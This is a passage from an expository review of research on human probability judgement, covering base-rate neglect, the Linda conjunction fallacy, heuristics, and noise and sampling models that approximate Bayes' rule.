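Earlier versions of the cab problem had similar results. In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman replaced the city's mix of cabs with the statement that green cabs cause 85% of the cab accidents. This suggests that green cabs have worse drivers, and people gave this base rate much more weight. In one of Bar-Hillel's versions, the witness has not seen the cab but remembers hearing an intercom, which 80% of the blue cabs and 20% of the green ones have. The arithmetic is the same as in the original, but neglect of the base rate largely disappeared. Bar-Hillel argued that people favour whichever information seems more relevant. A witness's report is about this particular cab, so it seems more relevant than a fact about all the city's cabs. A fact about intercoms is as general as the base rate, so people use both.

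Giving the base rate a causal role does not always reduce neglect. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, analysed data collected in 1988 from 48 people, nearly all of them students, who each solved 12 problems with the same structure. Some problems were about urns, some about cabs, and some about cabs with a base rate of drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents. The two kinds of cab problem produced about the same amount of neglect. This counts against Tversky and Kahneman's result more than against Krynski and Tenenbaum's, because the cysts in Krynski and Tenenbaum's problem explained the false alarms and did not change the base rate. Restating the probabilities as relative frequencies did not help either, but Gigerenzer and Hoffrage would not have expected it to, since relative frequencies do not supply the nested counts.

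The difference between urns and cabs was much larger:

| Evidence | Correct answer (average) | Urn problems | Cab problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball or witness | 38% | 38–44% | 60–77% |
| Three balls or witnesses | 88% | 36–41% | 71–84% |

With one piece of evidence, the average answer was nearly perfect for urns and far too high for cabs. With three, the urn answers were badly wrong instead, because people hardly responded to the two extra balls. So the same people neglected base rates in the cab problem and evidence in the urn problem.

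Kopp suggests that people divide a fixed amount of attention between the prior and the evidence, and that an urn draws attention to the prior while the eyewitness in the cab problem draws it to the evidence. In Kopp's formula, the weights on the prior and the evidence always sum to 1. This captures the contrast between the urn and cab problems, but no single division fits the urn problems. To reproduce the average answers, the prior would need roughly half of the weight after one ball is drawn and three quarters after three, so the setting alone cannot determine the weights.

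### An average that describes few people

All these figures are averages. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) found few people who use a little over half of the base rate, as a d of 0.60 would suggest a typical person does. They tested a wider range of problems than earlier studies, which had nearly always used very low base rates and accurate tests, and they fitted models to each participant separately. Neglect appeared across this wider range, but participants fell into two groups, one that ignored the base rate almost entirely and one that took almost full account of it.

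A mixture of this kind can easily produce an intermediate average. If half of a group answers 80% to the cab problem and the other half answers 41%, the mean is about 60%. Someone who answered 60% and gave the witness's evidence full weight would have a d of about 0.55, close to Benjamin's estimate, but nobody in the group reasons that way.

The two groups also seemed to reason differently. A Bayesian model best described those who used base rates, while a linear-additive model best described the others. In the linear-additive model, people multiply each number in the problem by a fixed weight and add up the results. For example, someone who gave the cab problem's base rate a weight of 0.1 and the witness's accuracy a weight of 0.9 would answer 73.5%. If half of the cabs were blue, their answer would rise only to 77%, whereas the correct answer would rise from 41% to 80%. A value of d would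 describe this person's answer to one problem but wouldn't explain how they reached it, because they aren't applying Bayes' rule with a weak prior.

### Learning from feedback

Someone who neglects base rates might still learn from seeing how often their judgements turn out wrong. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested this with the numbers from the cab problem. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes, and a test identified successes and failures correctly 80% of the time. In each of 200 rounds, a computer drew a project at random. Students estimated the probability of success given a positive test and given a negative one, then saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded. A record of all earlier rounds stayed on the screen.

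Half of the 128 students were told the 15% base rate and the test's 80% accuracy, and the other half had to learn from the rounds alone. Of those who were told, 56% began by ignoring the base rate completely, answering 80% for a positive test and 20% for a negative one. Only about 5% gave the Bayesian answers. The informed group's average answer for a positive test fell from 64% in the first round to 54% in the last, still well above the correct 41%. The students who had never seen the numbers ended closer, at 46%, even though the informed group had everything needed to solve the problem.

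This difference came from the students who had ignored the base rate at the start. The rest of the informed group ended up about as accurate as the uninformed group. By the last round, about a third of the informed students were still within ten percentage points of the answer that ignores the base rate completely, and about a third were within ten points of the frequencies they had seen, a split like the one Stengard and colleagues found.

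Esponda and colleagues concluded that many students failed to learn the right answer because they were confident and saw no reason to look for it. In another version of the experiment, they told students after the first round if their answers were wrong, but not what the right answers were. The average answer for a positive test then fell to 43% by the end. Confident students also paid less attention. When students could lock in their answers early and stop watching, only half of those who knew the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who did not. Students could learn the right answer when the computer summarised the results so far in a simple table, with final averages of 44% for those given the numbers and 41% for those without them.

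This may explain why earlier research found both successes and failures of learning. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, describe a 1982 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Beach. People who had seen, case by case, how often a condition occurred together with a test result later used the base rate. People who had seen only how often the condition occurred, and had read how reliable the test was, did not. The second group had experienced the base rate but still had to combine it with the test's reliability themselves.

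People can also learn the right answer without learning why it is right. When Esponda and colleagues gave both groups a new problem with a different base rate and test, and told everyone the numbers, the group that had known the numbers from the beginning did better, though it still showed some neglect. The others had matched the frequencies more closely earlier, but far more of them neglected the new base rate, perhaps because they had never had to work out what to do with one. In a related task, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023), in *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, used feedback to teach people to raise their estimate after a positive signal and lower it after a negative one. They found only weak evidence that the lesson carried over when the numbers changed.

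## Judging by resemblance and ease of recall

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people neglect base rates because they judge by resemblance. This explanation was part of a wider research programme, heuristics and biases, that became the main rival to the Bayesian description. Its central idea is that people who face a hard question about probability often answer an easier one without noticing. Kahneman calls this attribute substitution in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*. For example, people asked how likely Jack is to be an engineer report how much he resembles one.

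A person who underinfers might still be following Bayes' rule with the wrong weights. The statistician Dennis Lindley was similarly hopeful about human error in general, and thought that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". Tversky and Kahneman (1983) disagreed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They thought many judgements of probability start from impressions, such as similarity, that don't follow the rules of probability.

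### Two easier questions

Representativeness is the degree to which an instance resembles its category, or an outcome fits the process that produced it. Common things are usually representative, but not always. Tversky and Kahneman asked 105 Stanford students whether it was more representative of a female student there to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds or to weigh more than 135 pounds, and 68% chose the narrow range. When they asked another 102 students which group was larger, 78% chose the women over 135 pounds. People can therefore distinguish representativeness from frequency, but someone using the representativeness heuristic judges how probable something is by how representative it is.

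Availability is the ease with which examples come to mind. In one minute, students could list an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter "ing" word has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many of these words four pages of a novel would contain. Their median estimate was 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter, so they judged the "ing" words to be almost three times as common as the larger group that includes them.

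Both shortcuts often work, since frequent things tend to be typical and easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman compared them to judging distance by how sharp an object looks, which misleads people only when the air is unusually clear or hazy. They also described a third heuristic, anchoring, in which people start from an initial number and adjust too little.

### Linda the bank teller

The best-known evidence for representativeness concerns a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

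Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. So did 90% of graduate students who had taken some statistics and 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses. Another group ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class. The average rankings by probability and by resemblance were almost identical (correlation 0.98).

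This ranking is called the conjunction fallacy, because a conjunction (two things both being true) cannot be more probable than either of its parts:

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist)

The last term cannot be negative, so the first cannot be smaller than the second. This holds for any prior and any evidence. An unusual prior or an assumption the experimenter did not expect may explain an odd answer about pharaohs or cabs, but neither can justify the Linda ranking.

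The description fits feminist bank tellers better than bank tellers in general, which may be why the wrong answer is tempting. Suppose one bank teller in ten is a feminist, and the description fits 1 in 200 feminist bank tellers but only 1 in 1,000 bank tellers overall. Of 10,000 bank tellers, it fits 10, of whom 5 are feminists. Linda is therefore only half as likely to be a feminist bank teller as to be a bank teller, even though the description is five times as probable for a feminist bank teller as for a bank teller in general. Because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, however well the description fits feminists.

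Experts also made this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank patients' possible symptoms by how likely they were. One patient was a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average, 91% of the rankings put a combination of an unusual and a typical symptom above the unusual symptom alone.

### Could people have misread the question?

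A reader who sees both statements about Linda might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". The ranking would then be perfectly coherent. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions to make this reading less likely:

| Version | People | Put the conjunction above its part |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
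| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose one to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each, by graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

The error became less common as the question became clearer, so misreading may explain part of the original rate. But more than half of the untrained students still made it when the wording explicitly included both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments, one from resemblance and one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

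They also designed a bet that avoided the words "probability" and "and". People chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The main options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't appear unless the shorter one does too. But its share of green is closer to the die's, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it.

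In other experiments, each participant saw only one of the two statements, which rules out the "not a feminist" kind of reading. At a forecasting conference in July 1982, one group of professionals put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%. Adding the invasion made the event less probable, but the professionals judged it more than three times as probable because the invasion supplied a plausible cause.

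Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether incentives reduce the fallacy. Benjamin cites some in which it was about as common with monetary rewards as without them, but also a 2010 study by Charness, Karni and Levin in which it was much less common when people had incentives or worked in teams.

### Gigerenzer's objections

Gerd Gigerenzer argued that these experiments applied the rules of probability too narrowly. Some statisticians hold that probability concerns only repeated events, and whether Linda is a bank teller is not a repeated event. Ayton and Pascoe (1995), in *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?*, agree that no single probability is correct for such a statement, but still expect a person's probabilities to be coherent. Anyone who rejects probabilities for single events must also reject the Bayesian idea of a degree of belief, so the objection cannot show that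 people are Bayesian, though it may excuse their answers.

Gigerenzer also objected that people may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, pointed out that the word can also mean "plausible" or "credible". Listeners normally assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. In the mathematical sense, people could rank the conjunction below either of its parts without reading about Linda, so they sensibly choose a meaning that makes her description relevant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich rank the statements and then explain "probability" to an imaginary foreigner. Fifteen committed the fallacy, and only 7 of their group's 39 explanations were mathematical. But the students gave these explanations after ranking the statements, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

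Another of their experiments gives better support. If people first rate how typical Linda is of each category, they have already used the description and no longer need a special meaning of "probable" to make it relevant. Rating typicality first reduced the share of people who committed the fallacy from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among those who thought aloud. But not everyone who avoided the fallacy had noticed the rule. Twelve people who thought aloud gave one of two reasons for ranking the conjunction last: 5 mentioned that one class includes the other, and 7 thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

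Asking for counts had a larger effect, as natural frequencies do in updating problems. Tversky and Kahneman had found this themselves. When they asked students for percentages of men in a health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made this error. For the Linda problem, Hertwig and Gigerenzer calculated a median error rate of 87% across studies in which people ranked probabilities and 17% across those in which people estimated counts. Estimating instead of ranking seems to account for a little under half of this gap.

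Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that counts make it easier to see that one group lies inside another, but only for someone who considers both groups. They asked students to estimate how many women like Linda belonged to various categories. Most students who estimated both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers obeyed the rule. But when different students estimated each category, the average estimate was higher for feminist bank tellers.

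Hertwig suspected that people might read "and" as combining two groups. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes anyone who is either, and "bank tellers and active feminists" could likewise mean both groups together. He asked separate groups of 30 students in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. Their average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

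### A joint test

Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001) used the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as meaning everyone in either group. Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Participants also read about James, a rebellious dropout with artistic parents, and judged how many of 100 people like him were Republicans, artists or both. Each person estimated only one of the critical categories for each character, and the three experiments differed in how many unrelated categories each person also estimated.

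*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the version without unrelated categories on 1,032 people recruited online. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

| Category | 2001, one unrelated category | 2001, none | 2001, five | 2021, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
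| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Republicans and artists | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Republicans and are artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

In 2001, the new phrase removed the effect for Linda only when people judged a single category, which neither side had predicted. Kahneman suggested that comparing several categories encourages people to picture a typical member of each, while seeing only one encourages careful reading. Hertwig noted that adding unrelated categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for the conjunction. An experimenter could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing which unrelated categories to include.

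The larger replication favours Kahneman on the wording. Both phrases roughly doubled the estimate for Linda, even without unrelated categories, and the difference between the phrases was negligible. But neither phrase had this effect for James. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest this is because the description of James was less extreme, since people thought 36 in 100 people like him were artists, whereas 58 in 100 people like Linda were feminists. This explanation is consistent with representativeness, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

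### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Kahneman considered the conjunction fallacy an extreme symptom of a general tendency to overestimate the probability of events that are representative or easy to recall. A milder symptom is the unpacking effect, in which people give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, people put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Others who judged the parts separately gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

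Chandrashekar and colleagues found something similar when they asked the same people what percentage of all Americans, and of each sex, were bank tellers. On average, people thought that 8.6% of Americans were bank tellers, but that 21.5% of women and 9.9% of men were. If there are equal numbers of women and men, the estimates for each sex imply that 15.7% of Americans are bank tellers. Some participants may have misunderstood the percentages, so this is weaker evidence than the result about deaths.

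Availability can explain part of this effect, because mentioning cancer brings to mind deaths that "natural causes" does not. But Benjamin notes that the effect also occurs when the description of the whole names all its parts, when people are unlikely to have forgotten one. If a car won't start, for instance, people give "fuel or ignition problems" a lower probability than the total they give to fuel problems and ignition problems separately.

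Unpacking also makes priors harder to measure. A researcher who asks about natural causes and one who asks about particular diseases will get different priors from the same people, and no coherent prior can reproduce both sets of answers.

### When ignoring information helps

Gigerenzer and his colleagues also developed their own account of heuristics, based on precise rules that people might follow and how well those rules perform. They call a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits the environment where people use it. In such an environment, a simple rule can perform better than a fuller calculation, especially when data are scarce.

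Suppose cafés' average waiting times vary around the city average with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the wait on each visit varies around the café's own average with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. A customer who always uses the city average to estimate a café's average will have a mean squared error of 2², or 4. For a customer who averages the waits from n visits, the error is 6²/n, which is 12 after three visits and 1 after 36. The city average is slightly wrong for most cafés, but it is the better estimate after three visits because unusual waits can distort an average of so few.

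The same thing happens when people combine several clues. Take-the-best, one of the group's heuristics, compares two options on the most reliable clue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it against multiple regression, which weights every clue, on 20 sets of real data. Regression did better on the cases used to set the weights (77% correct against 75%), but take-the-best did better on new cases (71% against 68%).

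These results count against calculations that trust small samples too much, but not against Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who knew how much cafés differ would combine the city average with the visits. Their error would be 3 after three visits and 0.8 after 36, lower than either of the other customers' errors. The heuristic is attractive because it comes close to the Bayesian's accuracy with much less work. This defence does not apply to the Linda problem, because a shortage of data cannot make a conjunction more probable than either of its parts.

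### Can the heuristics predict answers in advance?

In 1996 Gigerenzer complained that heuristics such as representativeness "at once explain too little and too much", because researchers could fit one of them to almost any result after seeing it. Kahneman and Tversky had answered a similar worry in 1972. They argued that researchers can measure representativeness even without a general definition, because people agree about what resembles what. The experiments on Linda and the doctors measured it by having separate groups rate resemblance, and those ratings predicted the probability rankings very well.

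A formula for representativeness would allow predictions without a new survey, and Benjamin reviews several attempts to find one. People think that a fair coin is more likely to give HHTHTTTH than HTHTHTHT, although each has a probability of 1 in 256. Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed in 2001 that an outcome represents a process if it is more probable under that process than under an alternative. If the alternative is a coin that usually alternates, the irregular sequence is more representative of a fair coin. But if the alternative is a coin biased towards heads, the two sequences are equally representative, since each has four heads. The theory does not specify which alternative people have in mind.

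Chen Zhao's 2018 model measures the similarity between a hypothesis and the evidence as the geometric average of two probabilities, that of the hypothesis given the evidence and that of the evidence given the hypothesis. With equal weights, this is the square root of their product. In the example with 10,000 bank tellers, adding "feminist" to the hypothesis halves the first probability and multiplies the second by five. The similarity therefore rises by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6, so the model predicts the fallacy. It also predicts base-rate neglect. However, the model only ranks hypotheses, so it cannot supply the probabilities needed to calculate an expected utility.

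Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010) assumed instead that people think only of the most distinctive cases. Suppose 20% of women like Linda are feminist bank tellers, 10% are other bank tellers, 60% are feminist social workers and 10% are other social workers. A third of the bank tellers are not feminists, compared with a seventh of the social workers, so "bank teller" brings to mind a woman who is not a feminist. In the simplest version of the model, a person counts only the 10% who are non-feminist bank tellers when judging "bank teller", but counts all 20% when judging "feminist bank teller", and so judges the second more likely. The model can also explain why people underestimate an event whose parts don't come to mind, but not why they do so when the question lists the parts.

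Later models based on the same idea have had some success outside the laboratory. For example, they predict that people exaggerate real differences between groups, such as the slightly higher share of over-65s in Florida (17%, against 13% in the whole country). Studies of judges' bail decisions and of beliefs about immigrants fit this prediction. But each new application has needed further assumptions about what people compare with what.

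Representativeness therefore predicts the direction of an error when researchers have measured resemblance separately and when resemblance and probability clearly favour different answers. It is much worse at predicting how many people will make the error. In the Linda problem, that share ranged from none to about 90% depending on the format. Tversky and Kahneman did not claim to know how common such errors are in daily life, since they had designed their problems to produce them.

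## Approximating Bayes with noise, small samples and limited computation

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who misjudge a probability have often answered an easier question without noticing. People may instead be trying to answer the right question but lack the time, memory or computing power to do it properly. They could then follow something close to Bayes' rule and still make large errors, and the pattern of errors should depend on which of these they lacked.

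### Why nobody can do the full calculation

Bayes' rule is easy to apply when the only possibilities are a wet day and a dry one. But suppose a doctor considers 30 diseases, each of which a patient either has or does not have. That makes 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. To find the probability of any one disease, the doctor needs the total probability of the patient's symptoms:

P(symptoms) = Σ P(symptoms | combination) × P(combination)

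The sum runs over every combination of diseases, so each extra disease doubles the number of terms. With 300 diseases, there would be more terms than atoms in the observable universe. Because of sums like this, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls exact Bayesian inference intractable, meaning that the work soon exceeds what any brain or computer could do.

Modellers often answer that the brain only has to approximate the Bayesian result, but Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this does not remove the difficulty. They discuss finding the most probable combination of hypotheses given the evidence, an NP-hard problem that is part of many models of vision, language and social reasoning. Every known method that solves all cases of this problem can take time that grows exponentially with the size of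 the case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 1%.

These proofs concern methods that must work on every possible problem, but a method can be fast and accurate on problems with a helpful structure. For example, if 30 yes-or-no events form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, one can do the sum link by link, with a little over a hundred multiplications instead of a billion. Kwisthout and colleagues therefore want modellers to state which restrictions make their problem manageable. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that such restrictions are well understood for exact inference but less so for approximate inference.

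A problem can be hard even when there are few possibilities. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, gives the example of an investor who knows how a firm's condition, accounts, managers and auditors together produce its published report, but must still work out how likely that report would be from a healthy firm and from a failing one. Under a standard assumption about computation, Liu proves that no fast method always finds the best action, even with only two possible reports, unless one action is best whatever the firm's condition. Even if the investor settles for a good action after every report, no fast method without a random element can guarantee more than the investor would get by ignoring the report. Random sampling works if the number of possible reports is limited and the investor can accept occasional failures.

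Saying that people approximate Bayes' rule means little until a modeller specifies how they do it. One of the simplest ways is to remember some cases and count.

### Counting with an unreliable memory

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people judge how often something happens by counting remembered cases, but sometimes misread one. Someone who wants to know how often it rains might count a wet day as dry, or a dry day as wet. Let d be the chance of misreading a case (it is unrelated to the d in Grether's equation), and let p be the true proportion of wet days in memory. The person counts a share 1 − d of the wet days and a share d of the dry ones, so the average estimate is

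(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

If d is 0.1, people estimate on average that an event with a true proportion of 5% occurs 14% of the time, and that one with a true proportion of 95% occurs 86% of the time. Random mistakes produce this systematic bias because a rare event offers many more chances to count it when it didn't happen than to miss it when it did. Costello and Watts call their model probability theory plus noise.

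The model also explains the unpacking effect. When people judge n separate parts of an event, each estimate includes d, so the estimates for the parts should add up to more than the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d on average. For deaths from natural causes, people's estimates for the three parts added up to 15 points more than their estimate for the whole, which implies a d of 7.5%. For an event and its opposite, the errors cancel, so the two estimates should add up to 100% on average, as they do in experiments. Tversky and Koehler needed a separate assumption to explain why these two estimates add up to 100%.

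Costello and Watts's main test uses other sums in which the noise should cancel. For any two events, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The d that noise adds to each of the four estimates cancels out, because two of the estimates are added and two are subtracted. Suppose that 40% of days are rainy, 50% windy, 30% both and 60% at least one. With a d of 0.1, the average estimates are 42%, 50%, 34% and 58%. Three of the four are wrong, but adding the first two and subtracting the other two still gives zero.

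Costello and Watts calculated this sum for 83 people who each judged 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland. The average was 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 100, although people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases. Individual sums had a standard deviation of 27, so people were coherent only on average.

In a second experiment, with 66 students, the same sum averaged −3.9, and another sum that should also be zero averaged 3.8. Costello and Watts emphasise that the two together average almost exactly zero, but pooling them hides two small errors in opposite directions. Their other predictions did better. The model implies that some sums should equal d and others 2d, and the averages were close to this pattern. Students with a higher estimated d also committed the conjunction fallacy more often (correlation 0.57).

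The cancelling sum is weaker evidence for probability theory because a rival account also predicts it. Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and colleagues suggest that people average the probabilities of the two events, giving more weight to the lower one for "and" and to the higher one for "or". With probabilities of 20% and 60% and a weight of 0.7, the average is 32% for "A and B" and 48% for "A or B". These add up to 80%, as do the probabilities of the two events, so the cancelling sum is again zero. But an average of two different numbers is always above the lower one, so this account predicts the conjunction fallacy at least half the time. For some conjunctions the rate is below 10%, which the noise model can explain but averaging cannot.

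### Correcting for a small sample

Relying on a few cases is risky even with a perfect memory. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, give the example of someone at a village fair who wonders whether a throw will knock a coconut off its stand. If this person remembers or imagines a single throw, and it succeeds, the proportion of successes is 100%, which is plainly too confident. In their model, people correct for this with a general-purpose prior about how probable things are. If S of the N sampled cases are successes, the estimate is

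(S + β) / (N + 2β)

The prior has the same effect as adding β successes and β failures to the observed counts. If β is 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1, and a person samples five cases with a β of 1. The average number of successes is 0.5, so the average estimate is (0.5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.21, even though the person has not misremembered anything. About 59% of such samples contain no successes, and the estimate is then 1/7, or about 0.14.

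For a single event, this model gives the same average estimates as the noise model with d = β/(N + 2β), which is 1/7 in the example. But here the bias comes from a correction that reduces the average squared error of estimates from five cases by 29% if all probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common. The correction makes estimates of an event with a probability of 0.1 slightly worse, but improves estimates of events in the middle of the range by more.

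Correcting estimates with a prior makes them more accurate but less coherent. A person cannot consistently hold the same prior about "icy", "icy and frosty" and "icy but not frosty", because the first probability is the sum of the other two. A coherent prior would need a different correction for each kind of question. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people find it simpler to use the same correction every time, and they caution against concluding that people's judgements are as rational as their samples allow.

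The two models differ on how people estimate conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In the noise model, a person counts the days that are both icy and frosty and divides by the number of icy days, with errors in both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only icy days and estimates the chance of frost as they would any other probability. To compare the models, Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about two pairs of closely related descriptions of the weather, one rare ("icy" and "frosty") and one common ("normal" and "typical"). They calculated four sums for each pair. The noise model predicts that all the sums average zero, while the sampler predicts positive sums for the rare pair and negative sums for the common pair. Seven of the eight sums differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicted.

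The sampler also best fitted the average judgements of 40 of the 59 students, and of 52 of the 84 in an experiment with less closely related weather. It predicted the spread of individual answers better than the noise model only if people drew no more than about 17 samples. With more samples, the noise model did about as well in one experiment and better in the other. Zhu and colleagues note that a noise model could treat conditional probabilities as the sampler does, and would then make the same average predictions. The results are therefore better evidence about how people judge conditional probabilities than about whether a prior or noise causes the bias.

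### Can noise explain the Linda problem?

In the original noise model, the average estimate for "feminist bank teller" cannot exceed the average for "bank teller". Random variation will sometimes reverse the order, but no more than half the time. But when people chose between the two statements about Linda, 85% chose "feminist bank teller".

Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, reply that judging a conjunction takes two decisions per case instead of one, so people should misread conjunctions more often. If the chance of misreading rises from d to d + Δd, estimates of a rare conjunction move further towards 50%, and the average estimate for the conjunction can exceed the average for one of its parts. Costello and Watts simulated judgements of 29 conjunctions from a 1996 experiment by John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon. The simulated error rates differed from the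 real ones by 3.9 percentage points on average. But the program took the real error rates as an input and searched for a suitable true probability for each conjunction separately, which makes the close fit less surprising.

The simulation did badly on the conjunction with the highest error rate. In the experiment, 84% of people rated that conjunction above its less likely part, compared with 66% in the simulation. On average, people gave the part 21% and the conjunction 42%, but the simulated average for the conjunction was 22%. The simulated gap had to be small because, in the model, extra noise can raise the average for a conjunction above that of its part by at most Δd, which was 1.5 percentage points in the simulation. In the large online replication of the Linda problem, the gap was about 9 points.

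The Bayesian sampler can produce higher error rates if people draw fewer samples for conjunctions. Suppose someone thinks that 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers, imagines five such women when judging "bank teller" and only two when judging "feminist bank teller", and has a β of 1. In 77% of cases none of the five is a bank teller, and the estimate for "bank teller" is 1/7, or 14%. The estimate for the conjunction cannot be lower than 1/4, so the person commits the fallacy at least 77% of the time. But these settings fail for other conjunctions, because this person would never give a conjunction less than 25%. In Fisk and Pidgeon's study, average estimates for conjunctions of two unlikely events ranged from 8% to 19%, and for one of these conjunctions only 7% of people committed the fallacy.

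Zhu, Sanborn and Chater also point out that the fallacy is more common when people choose between the two statements than when they estimate probabilities. This is a difficulty because someone choosing could use the same imagined women for both statements, and the conjunction could then never seem more probable. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of earlier samples, so they have to draw new ones, and that they draw more samples when they have to give a number.

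Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, also dispute that noise explains the conjunction fallacy, citing newer experiments. Zhu and colleagues discuss one finding that their simple sampler cannot reproduce. On average, people sometimes judge C more likely than B once they know that A is true, but judge "A and B" more likely than "A and C". Costello and Watts have answered that the noise model can produce this reversal with the right settings.

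However, the standard explanation, resemblance, has difficulties too. In 1991, Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen asked people about aliens on imaginary planets, about whom nobody has a stereotype. People made as many conjunction errors as in problems like Linda's when the parts were as probable as in those problems. Errors were also just as common when a conjunction combined facts about two people, such as "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz", which no single person can resemble. Noise may therefore account for a general tendency to misjudge conjunctions, but it has not explained why the error is so common in the Linda problem.

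### Guesses that stay close to where they began

When people recall things, each memory depends on the one before, unlike independent samples. For example, people who list animals tend to name related ones together. Statisticians use a similar process, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, to avoid the enormous sum in Bayes' rule. In one version, the computer starts from any guess and considers another nearby. If the new guess is more probable given the evidence, the computer moves to it. If it is only a third as probable, the computer moves to it one time in three. The sum is the same for both guesses, so it cancels when the computer compares them. Over a long run, the chain visits each possible guess in proportion to its posterior probability, but a short run stays near its starting point.

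Falk Lieder and colleagues used this idea to explain anchoring. In a demonstration Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Both medians fit a chain that starts at the number on the wheel, moves towards about 34% and stops after covering 64% of the distance. If each step closed a fifth of the remaining gap, this would take four or five steps.

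Each step of adjustment reduces bias less than the last but takes just as long, so it can be rational to stop while some bias remains. People cannot tell how much bias is left without knowing the answer, but they can settle on a number of steps that usually balances accuracy against time. On this account, they should adjust further when errors matter more and less when time is more valuable. Lieder and colleagues varied these two factors separately in experiments published in 2018 and found both effects, whether people had produced the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenter.

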